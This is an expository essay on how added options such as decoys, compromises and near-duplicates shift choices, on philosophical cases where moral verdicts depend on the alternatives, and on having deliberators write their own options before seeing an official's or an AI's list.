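# How the Options on a Menu Change Ethical Choices

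## What it means for a list of options to change a choice

A menu, or option list, is the set of actions a person can choose from. A menu effect occurs when adding or removing other options changes how people choose between two options. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have studied these effects for more than half a century, mostly using choices among cars, beers or gambles. People face the same kind of choice whenever someone else drafts their list of options, as when a ministry writes a paper on policy options or an AI system sets out alternatives for a person who asks its advice.

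Suppose a flood has cut off a valley, and a panel of 100 citizens must advise on the rescue. Plan A rescues 90 people, and the helicopter crew has a 90 percent chance of coming back unhurt. Plan B rescues only 60 people, but the crew's chance is 95 percent. Forty members of the panel choose A and 60 choose B. An official then adds plan C to the list, which rescues the same 90 people as A but by a more dangerous route that lowers the crew's chance to 85 percent. Nobody has a reason to prefer C to A, and only two people pick it. But with C on the list, 54 people choose A and 44 choose B. The panel's advice has changed from B to A, although neither plan has changed. These numbers are fictitious, but real people have shown the same pattern.

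C is a dominated option because it is worse than A in at least one respect and better in none. It is also a decoy, an added option that few people choose but that changes how people choose between the others. The option that the decoy helps (here A) is called the target, and the option that loses choices to the target (here B) is called the competitor.

### Two tests for a set of choice shares

Choice theorists have two standard conditions for deciding whether a longer list has disturbed a choice. The stricter one is independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA: the odds between two options do not depend on which others are on the list. Write P(A | S) for the share of people who choose A from list S. Then for any two lists S and T that contain both A and B,

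P(A | S) / P(B | S) = P(A | T) / P(B | T).

Economists use the same name for several conditions, so Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues call this one the constant ratio rule in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*.

Regularity is weaker. It requires only that adding an option never raises the share of people who choose an existing one. If T contains everything in S and something more,

P(A | T) ≤ P(A | S).

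The table puts three different newcomers through both tests, again with invented shares.

| Third plan on the list | A | B | Third plan | Odds A to B | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | – | 0.67 | – | – |
| One that draws evenly on both | 32 | 48 | 20 | 0.67 | holds | holds |
| A close alternative to A | 24 | 56 | 20 | 0.43 | fails | holds |
| C, which A dominates | 54 | 44 | 2 | 1.23 | fails | fails |

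The first added option takes a fifth of A's supporters and a fifth of B's, so the odds between A and B don't change. The close alternative to A takes 16 of A's 40 supporters but only 4 of B's 60. This changes the odds, which violates IIA, but regularity still holds because neither original plan gains supporters. Adding C raises A's support from 40 to 54, which violates both conditions.

Any list that breaks regularity also breaks IIA. The whole panel first chose between A and B, so if A's share rises when an option is added, B's must fall, which changes the odds between them. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) state in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* that regularity is necessary but not sufficient for IIA.

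If every member of the panel has a fixed ranking of all possible plans and picks the highest-ranked plan on the list, adding a plan can stop someone from choosing A but can never lead them to choose it. Such a population will therefore always satisfy regularity, whatever the mix of rankings, but may easily violate IIA. So a shift in the odds alone is weak evidence that the list affected how anyone compared A with B, while a rise in A's share is much stronger evidence, provided that the groups who saw the two lists were alike and large enough for chance not to explain the difference.

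### Near-duplicates: the red bus and the blue bus

The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 the best-known rule that satisfies IIA. Each option x has a fixed positive value v(x), and people choose it in proportion to that value:

P(A | S) = v(A) / (sum of v(x) over every x in S).

The shares of A and B have the same sum in the denominator, so it cancels when one divides A's share by B's, and the odds are always v(A) to v(B).

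The economist Gérard Debreu identified the problem with Luce's rule in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In the version that became standard, which *Debreu's choice model* summarises, half of commuters take a car and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. Under Luce's rule the three options have equal values and each gets a third of commuters, so the new bus cuts predicted car use from 50 percent to 33. One would instead expect the car to keep its half and each bus to get a quarter. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), who use two buses and a train in their example, regard this as the main shortcoming of Luce's model.

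On the sensible prediction, adding the red bus changes the odds of car to blue bus from 1:1 to 2:1, so IIA fails even though nobody has made a mistake. The people who now take the red bus were already choosing to go by bus, and the new list only splits the bus riders between two colors. Regularity holds, since the car's share stays the same and the blue bus's share falls.

Amos Tversky, also a psychologist, proposed a rule in 1972, elimination by aspects, that gives the right probabilities for the buses. It belongs to a family of models that, according to the lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models*, treat an option as a set of valued aspects. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely to come up, eliminates every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option remains. Suppose "being a car" and "being a bus" are equally important and colour hardly matters.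 Half the time, "car" comes up first and the car is chosen. The other half of the time, "bus" comes up first, the car is eliminated, and a trivial aspect such as colour decides which bus to take. The car is therefore chosen half the time and each bus a quarter of the time.

When the options have no aspects in common, the first aspect drawn determines the choice, and Tversky's rule gives the same shares as Luce's. *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) lists the multinomial logit model, the usual statistical form of Luce's rule, as a special case of Tversky's. Both rules imply regularity.

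Near-duplicates can still reverse a decision even when the people deciding make no mistake. Suppose that 60 of the 100 panel members would evacuate the valley and 40 would have residents shelter where they are. If the list offers "evacuate by the north road", "evacuate by the south road" and "shelter", the votes may split 30, 30 and 40, so that sheltering wins on first choices. This result does not violate regularity. Asking about evacuation first and the road afterwards would avoid the reversal, as would adding the two evacuation votes together before announcing a winner.

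### Where the third option has to lie

Most research on menu effects describes each option by two attributes and treats it as a point on a plot. The rescue plans can be plotted this way, with the crew's safety on the horizontal axis and the number of people rescued on the vertical axis, so plans farther up and to the right are better.

```
 People
 rescued
  120 | E
      |
   96 |             S
   90 | C1             A
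   75 | C3             C2
   60 |                               B
      +-----------------------------------
        85          89 90             95
        Crew's chance of coming back unhurt (%)
```

A and B each win on one attribute, so neither dominates the other. Three kinds of newcomer matter.

The attraction effect is a gain for the target when someone adds an option that the target dominates and the competitor does not. To help A, the new plan must therefore be no safer than A and rescue no more people than A, but it must rescue more than B's 60. If it rescued 60 or fewer, B would dominate it too. The three positions have standard names based on where they lie relative to the target. C1, which is plan C from the opening example, is a range decoy. It is worse than A only on safety, where A is already weak, so it stretches the range of safety levels on the list. C2 is a frequency decoy,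 worse than A only on the number rescued, where A is strong. C3 is worse on both and is called a range-frequency decoy. To help B instead, the new plan would have to be safer than A but no safer than B, and rescue no more people than B.

The compromise effect occurs when people choose an option more often because a change to the list has placed it between two extremes. Plan E rescues 120 people at 85 percent safety. Moving from A to E gives up as much safety per extra person rescued as moving from B to A, and no plan dominates E. Adding E makes A the middle option, and experiments by the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson in 1989 showed that this position makes an option more attractive.

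S rescues 96 people at 89 percent safety, which makes it similar to A but neither better nor worse overall. Most of the people who choose S should be people who would otherwise have chosen A. A's loss of support is called the similarity effect, and it is a milder form of the bus problem.

S and E lie in the same direction from A, so A is "in the middle" in both cases. S should hurt A and E should help it, but they differ only in their distance from A, and no line on the plot marks where one region ends and the other begins. A drafter can use a new option's position to decide which effect to look for, but needs the choice shares to determine which one occurred. Davis-Stober and colleagues show that the similarity and compromise effects, as originally defined, can both occur in a population that satisfies regularity, while the attraction effect, as originally defined, cannot.

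The plot also assumes that people judge the two attributes separately. Rath and colleagues illustrate what happens if they don't, using the question of which rectangle has the largest area. A target 10 units wide and 5 high and a competitor 5 wide and 10 high both have an area of 50. A decoy with an area of 40 can be inferior to only the target when people compare widths and heights separately, but it is inferior to both when they compare areas. Their stricter test for a decoy is to offer the options in pairs. Nearly everyone should prefer the target to the decoy, while people should split about evenly between the competitor and the decoy. This test is useful for ethical options because their attributes seldom have numerical values.

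### The discovery of the attraction effect

The effect was first reported in marketing research. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets, with two attributes for each product. In one beer problem, the target cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while the competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A range decoy cost the same as the target but was rated only 40.

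Students picked the decoys about 2 percent of the time, but adding one raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points on average. One car's share rose from 44 to 66 percent. Range decoys produced the largest gain, 13 points, compared with 8 for range-frequency decoys and 4 for frequency decoys. The average gain was 16 points for television sets and 2 for lotteries, and the target did not gain in 6 of the 24 comparisons. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share was 53 percent, compared with 56 percent with a decoy, a difference of only 3 points. Huber and colleagues attributed this smaller difference to students repeating their earlier answers.

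Some of these numbers are modest, but they contradict regularity, a part of choice theory that had looked safe. The similarity effect had already contradicted IIA, and theorists had replaced Luce's rule with more flexible ones, but nearly all the replacements kept regularity. Luce remarked in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that data had not yet contradicted. The few known counterexamples required the chooser to follow a special rule, which the students had no evident need to do. For example, if someone never orders the most expensive dish on a menu, that dish becomes acceptable once a more expensive one is added.

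The direction of the shift was also unexpected, because theorists thought a new option would hurt whatever it most resembled, and the decoys usually resembled the target, which gained. Dominated options had also seemed harmless. Luce had left them out of his theory, as did many later experiments, and it was natural to suppose that people discard them first and then choose as if they had never been there. Huber and colleagues suggested another reason why nobody had noticed the effect earlier. An ordinary new option takes a good share of the choices, which can hide any boost it gives to a similar option, whereas a decoy that takes 2 percent hides very little. So on any list under review, a popular new option may have tilted the choice between the old ones without breaking regularity.

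Researchers still dispute why decoys work and how far the effect extends beyond simple two-attribute problems. Regularity has held up fairly well outside decoy experiments. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite a 2020 study that tested random utility, the broad class of models that implies regularity, on 141 people and found strong evidence against it in only four.

Theorists have also struggled to find one simple rule that explains everything on the plot. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) studies two rules. The multiplicative rule gives an option credit only for attributes on which it ranks first. It satisfies regularity, so it cannot produce the attraction effect unless the decoy also changes which attributes people consider. The additive rule gives credit for every rank and, if both attributes get equal attention,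 works like a points system. With only A and B, first place on an attribute earns two points and second place one, so the plans tie at three each. When C3 is added, the ranks earn three, two and one points. A then gets five points, B four and C3 three, so the decoy breaks the tie in A's favour. If the extreme plan E replaces C3, all three plans get four points, because A comes second on both attributes while B and E each come first on one and last on the other. The additive rule can therefore produce the attraction effect, but it cannot produce the compromise effect because the middle plan never pulls ahead.

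## When a moral verdict may rightly depend on the alternatives

Adding a second, identical bus changes the odds between car and bus, even though no commuter makes a mistake. The economist Amartya Sen went further, claiming that a sensible person can have a good reason to reverse a choice between two options when a third appears. If Sen is right, anyone checking a list of options can't treat every menu effect as a fault, and needs a way to tell the reasonable shifts from the others.

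Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, criticized a family of rules for a single person's choices. Under Chernoff's condition, one of the weakest of these rules, a person who picks x and rejects y from a short list will not pick y from a longer list that still contains x. Sen called the idea behind such rules "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking beyond the choices to the person's aims, values or norms.

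### Manners, fairness and what a list reveals

Sen's best-known example, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote at length, concerns a dinner guest who finds one apple left in the fruit basket. The guest politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, the guest would have taken one. Let x be taking nothing, y taking one particular apple and z taking the other, and let C stand for what the guest chooses from a list:

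C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

This violates Chernoff's condition. A hundred such guests would also violate regularity, because the share choosing y would rise from zero to about half, yet none of them would have made a mistake. Someone who never takes the largest slice of cake behaves the same way. This person takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when a large one is also offered.

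Sen returned to the subject in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), which distinguishes what people end up with from how they come to have it. A guest at a garden party may be delighted to sit in the most comfortable chair if the host insists, yet refuse to rush over and claim it, even though the guest would end up in the same chair either way.

Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa had published similar examples in 1957. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) retell one about an arbitrator in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*. In a version with invented numbers, two farms share 100 hours of pumping, either could use them all, and the arbitrator awards 50 hours to each. The arbitrator then learns that the second farm's pipes can take no more than 50 hours. The equal split is still possible, and the only divisions ruled out are ones the arbitrator had already rejected.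 But the equal split would now give the second farm the most it could get, while the first would still fall 50 hours short. An arbitrator who thinks both sides should bear some disappointment might now award 60 hours to the first farm and 40 to the second. Critics can argue that disappointment should not count, but that is a dispute about fairness, which the pattern of choices alone can't settle.

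In Luce and Raiffa's other example, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can have fish or steak, and orders fish because a mediocre kitchen may ruin a steak. The waiter then says that frog's legs and fried snails are also available. The diner wants neither, but knows from experience that only good restaurants serve them, and switches to steak. In Sen's version, a person accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Sen used the term "epistemic value" for what a chooser can learn from the options on a menu.

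Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish these examples by whether the preference can be described without mentioning the other options. The diner's wish for a well-cooked steak can be, and the menu matters only as a clue to how good the kitchen is. The rule against taking the last apple, by contrast, makes no sense without reference to what is in the basket. So a diner who already knew the kitchen would have no reason to switch, while the guest would leave the last apple however much they knew. People who read a default as a recommendation are learning from the menu, as the diner does.

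A commenter on the forum post *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* proposed showing people every option in advance and then having them choose from a shorter list. The commenter could think of no sensible preference that would still violate IIA under this procedure. It would remove the violation in the diner's case, because the diner would know about the snails before ordering, but it would make no difference to the guest at the fruit basket.

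### The all-or-nothing problem

Some decisions about life and death have the same structure as decisions about manners. The philosopher Joe Horton described the standard case in "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017). Two children are about to die. A passer-by can do nothing, lose both arms saving one child, or lose both arms saving both children.

Suppose the passer-by cannot save both children. Doing nothing is permissible, since morality does not demand such a sacrifice, and so is heroically saving one child. Now add the option of saving both. Doing nothing still seems permissible, for the same reason as before. But saving only one child now seems wrong, because the other dies and nobody gains anything by it. These verdicts violate what philosophers call expansion consistency: if two acts are both permissible when they are the only ones available, then adding another act must leave both permissible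 or make both wrong.

Gordon-Solmon (2020) explained the combination by asking what entitles the passer-by to refuse. The entitlement protects only the passer-by's arms. Someone who has decided to give up their arms anyway has no other interest to weigh against the second child's life, and so must save both children.

Horton noticed that the two verdicts have a troubling implication when combined with a principle that looks obvious: we ought to do a permissible act rather than a wrong one. Suppose a passer-by dislikes one of the children and is willing to save only the other. It follows that this person ought to save neither, and a child who could have been saved dies.

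Horton's proposed solution was to make the duty depend on willingness. People who are unwilling to give up their arms may do nothing, but those who are willing to give them up for one child must save both, and should at least save one if they won't save both. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, raises two difficulties. On Horton's view, nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever goes beyond the call of duty, since being willing to make it already creates the duty. Generous people also have more demanding duties than selfish people. If one person agonises before keeping their arms and another keeps theirs without a thought, only the one who agonised has done wrong.

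Pummer rejects the seemingly obvious principle that someone who won't take the best option must take another permissible option rather than a wrong one. The principle works for a choice between a kind remark, a nasty remark and silence, since someone who isn't going to say anything kind should keep quiet. But a nasty remark is worse than silence, whereas saving one child is better than saving none. In Pummer's example, a person can press one button that saves a hundred children, or another that saves the same hundred and also a further child's foot. Pressing either button drops the person into a pit of red-hot coals to die in agony. Pressing neither is permissible, but pressing the first is wrong because it needlessly lets a child lose a foot. The principle implies that someone who won't press the second button must let all hundred children die, which Pummer calls absurd. When there are two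 children to save, Pummer holds that a person should save both or neither, but that someone who isn't going to save both may still save one.

These positions imply different things about survey answers. Suppose that 30 of 100 people would save one child when that is the most they can do, and 70 would do nothing. If we then add "save both" to the list and the 30 switch to it, regularity holds. If a few of the 30 switch to "do nothing" instead, the share for doing nothing rises and regularity fails. Under Horton's principle, people who refuse to save both children ought to switch to doing nothing, unless their willingness changes the duty. Pummer allows this switch but doesn't require it. If we ask people whether saving one child is *wrong*, rather than what they would do, many answers should change with the list, and those changes are not inconsistent.

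### Secondary permissibility

In Horton's case, an added option makes a good act wrong. The philosopher Frances Kamm described cases in which an added option makes a harmful act permissible, which she called secondary permissibility. Graham (2023), in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, illustrates this with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Someone can turn the trolley onto a sixth person, killing them, or hurl that same person into its path, which stops the trolley but leaves the person paralysed. Doing nothing is always an option too. The table gives the verdicts that most people find intuitive.

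| Ways of saving the five | Turning the trolley (kills the sixth person) | Hurling the sixth person (paralyses them) |
|---|---|---|
| Turning only | permissible | – |
| Hurling only | – | wrong |
| Both | wrong | permissible |

Hurling does less harm than turning, but it uses a person as a means, while turning causes a death as a side effect. Many philosophers think that harming someone as a means needs a stronger justification. But when both acts are possible, the person who would be used is the one who would otherwise die, and paralysis is better for them than death.

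*Contrastive Consent and Secondary Permissibility* (2022), also by Pummer, explains the change by a special form of consent. The sixth person must agree to something like "you may hurl me rather than turn the trolley onto me", even while refusing to agree to either act on its own. Graham objects that nobody talks like this and that hurling seems permissible without any such statement. Even if the sixth person doesn't care which happens, the rescuer may choose the act that does less harm. Graham thinks that, at most, the sixth person must not actively prefer death to paralysis. But if hurling would only break an arm, even a preference for being killed would not make turning the trolley permissible.

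Graham also denies that harming someone as a means is worse in itself. Suppose either of two buttons is certain to save the five. One carries a tiny risk of killing a bystander as a side effect, and the other carries an equally tiny risk of paralysing a different bystander as a means. Graham judges that only the button that risks paralysis is permissible, which would be odd if using people as a means carried extra moral weight. Graham instead proposes that some causal routes to saving people are open to us and others are closed, without one kind of harm being worse than the other.

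Some philosophers reject Kamm's principle altogether. *Against substitutive harm* grants that it is very appealing but disputes that the people harmed under it end up no worse off than they would otherwise permissibly have been. Hurling is supposed to be acceptable because turning is permissible, but the table shows that turning becomes wrong as soon as hurling is possible. A defender of the principle therefore has to compare hurling with what would have been permissible if hurling had been impossible, and explain why that is the right comparison.

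If Kamm is right, a survey that offers only hurling or doing nothing should find little support for hurling, and adding the option of turning the trolley should greatly increase that support. Her explanation applies only when the people harmed as a means would otherwise have been harmed as a side effect. If support for hurling rises just as much when the trolley would be turned onto somebody else, the respondents are not applying Kamm's principle. Peter Unger argued instead that dilemmas with added options correct mistaken reactions to the shorter list.

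### Redescribing the options

Defenders of consistency conditions can reply that the options in all these cases were badly described. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different acts, so the guest who refuses the first and does the second has not reversed a preference. Likewise, "saving the only child one can save" differs from "saving one child and needlessly leaving another to die".

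In Bossert and Suzumura's account of Sen's tea example, the invited person prefers tea in a drug-free house to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house with cocaine. When the invitation mentions only tea, accepting could mean having tea in either kind of house. Once the host also offers cocaine, accepting can only mean having tea in a house with cocaine, but the person's ranking hasn't changed.

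For the apple, Bossert and Suzumura keep the plain descriptions and add norms. A norm is a set of pairs, each containing a list and an option that one may not choose from it. The chooser removes the forbidden options and picks the best of the rest. "Do not take the last apple" forbids y on the list {x, y} and forbids nothing on {x, y, z}. A guest who ranks an apple above nothing then makes both of Sen's choices from one stable ranking.

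Critics object that this method can excuse any pattern of choices. The flood panel moved from plan B to plan A after an official added C, a more dangerous version of A. If "choosing A" and "choosing A when a worse version of A is on the list" count as different acts, the panel was not inconsistent. Norms can be used the same way, since any set of choices counts as consistent if the norm for each list forbids whatever the person did not choose. Bossert and Suzumura put almost no restriction on where norms come from, though they say they do not endorse arbitrary ones.

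Any useful redescription therefore needs a limit. The philosopher John Broome proposed in 1991 that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Bhattacharyya and colleagues start from the criterion the person is using. On their account, choosing an apple from one basket is the same act as choosing it from another unless the baskets differ in some way the criterion refers to. This makes it possible to test whether a person is using a given criterion. If politeness is why a guest leaves a lone apple in the basket, adding a second apple should change the choice, but adding another pear should not. If adding the pear also changes the choice, politeness is the wrong explanation.

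Both limits depend on a judgement about which differences matter, and that judgement can't be derived from the choices themselves. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept this, and conclude that redescription restores formal consistency but does not refute Sen. On either camp's view, then, someone checking a list needs a reason why the added option should matter to the choice between the others.

### A test for a legitimate shift

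The reasons in these examples concern whether the added option changes what the other acts are, what they show about the person who does them, or what the chooser knows.

| Added option | What it changes | Shift it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| A second apple | The act: taking an apple no longer uses up the last one | From nothing to an apple |
| A larger slice of cake | What the act shows: taking the medium slice no longer looks greedy | From the small slice to the medium one |
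| Frog's legs and snails | Knowledge: the kitchen is probably good | From fish to steak |
| Saving both children at the same cost | The act: saving one now needlessly leaves another to die | Saving one goes from permissible to wrong |
| Turning the trolley onto the same person | The act: hurling now replaces a death with paralysis | Hurling goes from wrong to permissible |
| Plan C, a more dangerous version of plan A | Nothing, if the panel learns nothing from it | None |

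People can find a reason for almost any shift in moral verdicts after the fact. It is safer to write down the reason before anyone sees the results, along with the direction in which it should shift verdicts and a change to the options that should have no effect. Even then, a good reason shows only that a shift could be legitimate. Some people may have changed their verdicts for a bad reason, so it helps to ask them why.

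The panel might still learn something from Plan C, for example that officials consider an 85 percent chance of a safe return acceptable. The drafter can check whether this explains the shift by giving the same information to a group that sees only A and B. If that group still prefers B while the group that sees C prefers A, the information does not explain the difference, and the shift needs another defence. A panel member might say that A and B seemed equally good and that C only broke the tie. That could excuse the panel member, but the official who added C would still control which way the tie broke.

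## Having deliberators write their own options first

Panel members can reduce an official's control over a close choice by writing their own lists before they see the official's. Each member notes what the decision should achieve and what actions might achieve it, and someone then merges the lists. Several experiments suggest that this adds good options that would otherwise be missing. It is much less certain whether it also makes people harder to sway with a decoy or a default.

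### From private aims to a merged list

The method owes most to the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. Keeney (2021) gives the order as defining the decision, identifying everything it should achieve, and only then creating alternatives. For the flood panel, the steps might go like this:

1. Members write down their aims, such as rescuing as many people as possible, getting the crew home, reaching children first and keeping a helicopter free for the hospital. Aims come before options because people who start from plans A and B may never think of an aim that both plans neglect.
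2. They take each aim in turn and write down ways of achieving it. Protecting the crew might suggest using boats or waiting for the wind to drop, and neither is a variation on the official's helicopter plans.
3. They do all this alone, before any discussion. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, cite earlier work by Kohn and Smith, who found that people who see others' ideas while brainstorming come up with a narrower range.
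4. Someone merges the lists and combines entries that describe the same plan in different words. Otherwise near-duplicates can split the vote, as the two evacuation roads did. It is also worth looking for entries that are plainly worse than others, since a panel member can write a decoy by accident.
5. Members check the merged list for anything lost or distorted, because whoever merges the lists now has some of the power that the official had.

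### How much people leave out

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) measured how many of their own aims people can name without help. Business students listed every aim that mattered to them in choosing a business school or a summer internship. They then ticked the aims that mattered on a prepared list of about 30, and marked the ones they had already written down.

| Decision | People | Aims they had written down | Further aims they ticked |
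|---|---|---|---|
| Business school (full-time students) | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (executive students) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, people had missed slightly more than half of the aims they ended up with, and many of the missing aims were important. The executive students ranked their aims a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35 percent ranked first an aim they had not written down. The internship students were choosing an internship at the time and had a week to think, a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people, but they still missed important aims. They rated the aims they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for those they had written.

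The internship students did not rate every aim they were shown highly. Bond and colleagues added an aim that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the final ratings, and its average was only 2.9. The prepared list may still have persuaded the students to care about some plausible aims.

Merging several people's lists recovers much of what each person leaves out. In 1995 Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each on what a new company, Seagate Software, should achieve. Each then received a written list of their aims to correct. The merged list had 39 specific aims. The average executive had named 14 of them, and only one had named more than half. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that two of these executives picked at random would together have named 58 percent of the aims on average, three would have named 72 percent, and six 90 percent.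 These figures are too high if all 12 overlooked something.

Keeney asked the 12 executives about the company's aims for society, among other things, but only one named a specific aim. Merging lists can't add an aim that nobody thought of, so it matters who is invited to write, especially for ethical decisions.

People overlook options as well as aims. Siebert and Keeney's *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (2015) reports five studies. In the first, people identified fewer than half of their options for important personal decisions, and the options they missed were, on average, as good as the ones they identified. In the other four, prompting people with their aims increased both the number and the quality of the options they created.

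How people are asked for their aims also affects how many they list. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) tested giving people sample aims, giving them categories to fill, and challenging them to do better. People listed more aims, without a drop in quality, when they were given category names or when the challenge came with a warning that important aims were missing. A form for the flood panel could therefore have headings for the people in the valley, the crew, and people elsewhere who may need the helicopter, and could warn members that most people miss about half of what matters to them.

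None of this proves that the final decisions improve. In 2008, Bond and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence that omitting aims leads to worse choices.

### Wrong acts that do not come to mind

Self-written lists may also leave out acts that are normally wrong, because people tend to overlook them. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) had people read short stories about someone with a problem, such as a car that breaks down on the way to the airport, and judge which solutions were possible. Phillips reports in TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* that half the participants had 1.5 seconds for each answer and half had unlimited time to judge the same 144 possibilities. Time made no real difference for ordinary acts such as taking a taxi. But people in a hurry called immoral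 or irrational acts, such as hijacking a passing car, impossible almost 40 percent of the time, while people who could reflect rarely did.

In *The moral landscape of war*, Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the finding in a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed their study plan before they collected data. In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed wider research and concluded that the acts people consider by default are likely to occur and generally valuable.

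Ignoring immoral acts usually saves effort and loses little. But in a hard ethical choice, every good option may break some ordinary rule. A panel member might never think of taking private boats without permission, because taking other people's property is normally wrong, but might approve at once if someone else proposed it. The experiments don't show how often this happens when people have time to write, since judging an act impossible in 1.5 seconds is different from failing to think of it in ten minutes. A sensible precaution is a second round of writing in which members list what could be done if the usual permissions and rules did not apply. The panel can then discuss whether any of those acts would be justified.

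### Whether writing first would weaken menu effects

Researchers have long assumed that the other options on a list sway people because people have no settled preferences and form them by comparing the options. If so, someone who has already written down their aims should be harder to sway.

Most of the evidence relevant to this idea comes from choices between products. In one experiment with 118 business undergraduates, some students first chose between pairs of products, others chose from the same pairs with a decoy added, and a control group did something unrelated. After a five-minute break, everyone chose from lists in which a middle product lay between two extremes. The control group picked the middle product 49 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for students who had seen plain pairs and 31 percent for those who had seen decoys. In a second experiment, 181 students made repeated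 choices between laptops. Adjusted for earlier choices, the odds of later picking a middle laptop were 2.35 times as high for students who had seen plain pairs as for those who had seen decoys.

This supports writing first only indirectly, because the students chose from lists that researchers had prepared instead of writing their own. Choosing from a plain pair also made almost no difference, even though it gave students practice in weighing one attribute against the other. Only the decoy lists reduced choices of the middle option, perhaps because they taught students to give one attribute more weight. If so, an earlier menu effect was still influencing the students, and they were not resisting menu effects at all.

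Liu and Trueblood's *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice* gives a reason for doubt. Online workers chose between jobs that involved counting shapes, some with more rounds and others with more shapes per round. Among workers who at first chose without having to do the work, 49 percent preferred the shorter, harder of the two main jobs. That rose to 66 percent once they had to do the jobs they chose, so they had apparently learned what they liked.

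Even with clearer preferences, these workers still chose differently when a third job was added, but in the opposite direction to the usual compromise effect. Before they had to do the jobs they chose, the shorter job's share was 23 percent when it was in the middle and 41 percent when it was at one end. Afterwards the shares were 21 and 56 percent. A similarity effect may explain part of this gap.

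*Fast then Slow* found that people favoured the decoy's target in the first few seconds, but that the effect shrank or disappeared as they revised their choices, unless they were indifferent between the options. Writing down aims might therefore protect people from decoys by slowing them down or by breaking a tie. If two rescue plans still seem equally good afterwards, a decoy could tip the choice. Writing could even make people more likely to choose a middle option, because someone who checks each plan against a long list of aims may come to prefer the one that does tolerably well on all of them.

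### Writing before or after an AI's suggestions

An AI adviser can list options in seconds, so people need to decide whether to write their own before or after seeing its list. Qin and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to two groups and asked them for ideas in support of a health claim, such as that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. One group could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other first had to write at least three ideas alone. The final ideas of those who wrote first overlapped less with the AI's, scoring 0.648 on a measure of shared wording from 0 to 1, compared with 0.899 for the other group. Those who wrote first also produced slightly more ideas and felt that the ideas were more their own. Some of the difference in overlap was inevitable, because they could not copy their first ideas from the AI. The task of supporting a given claim was also easier than finding options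 for a dilemma.

Consulting an AI may widen people's thinking about an ethical question. Choi (2026), in *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, asked 29 people whether a company should tell customers about a product defect. Those who had to consult an AI before answering considered an average of 2.3 distinct perspectives, such as the legal or the technical one, compared with 0.9 for those who could not use AI. The groups did not differ reliably in how many counterarguments they gave, and most people in every group favoured disclosure. The evidence is weak because each group had only nine or ten people and was recruited separately instead of by random assignment, but it suggests a reason to add an AI's list of options after people have written their own.

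People who write their own options first can still take up one that an AI adds later. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, asked 192 young adults to name two options for a major decision they faced, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. Some then talked to AI-generated older versions of themselves, one for each option and one for a third that the system had devised from their goals, such as becoming a professor of bioengineering. These participants adopted a new alternative more often than a control group that only imagined the future. That could be a benefit, since the third option may have suited them better. But participants who met only one older self moved towards whichever option it represented, so naming two options in advance did not make them immune to a one-sided presentation. The experiment can't show whether naming options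 first reduced the AI's influence, because everyone did it.

Moral judgments can also depend on who wrote the options. Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger found in *Human vs. LLM-Generated Possibilities Shape Moral Judgments* that people blamed an agent more after considering actions listed by a language model than after listing possible actions themselves. The researchers attribute this to differences in the kinds of action on the two lists. The extra blame would be justified only if the model's alternatives were realistic. The model may have listed good alternatives that people failed to think of, or actions that nobody could reasonably have expected of the agent.

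### An experiment that would settle the matter

No experiment appears to have tested directly whether writing options first reduces attraction, compromise or default effects in ethical choices. In 2008, Bond and colleagues proposed a similar test that would help some people list their aims for a hypothetical decision and see whether they then broke fewer rules of rational choice.

For the flood panel, half the participants could spend ten minutes writing aims and options while the other half spent ten minutes summarising the facts, so that extra thinking time could not explain the result. Everyone would then choose from plans A and B plus a decoy picked at random, either plan C, which helps A, or a similar decoy that helps B. For each half, the pull of the decoys would be

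pull = P(A | decoy that helps A) − P(A | decoy that helps B).

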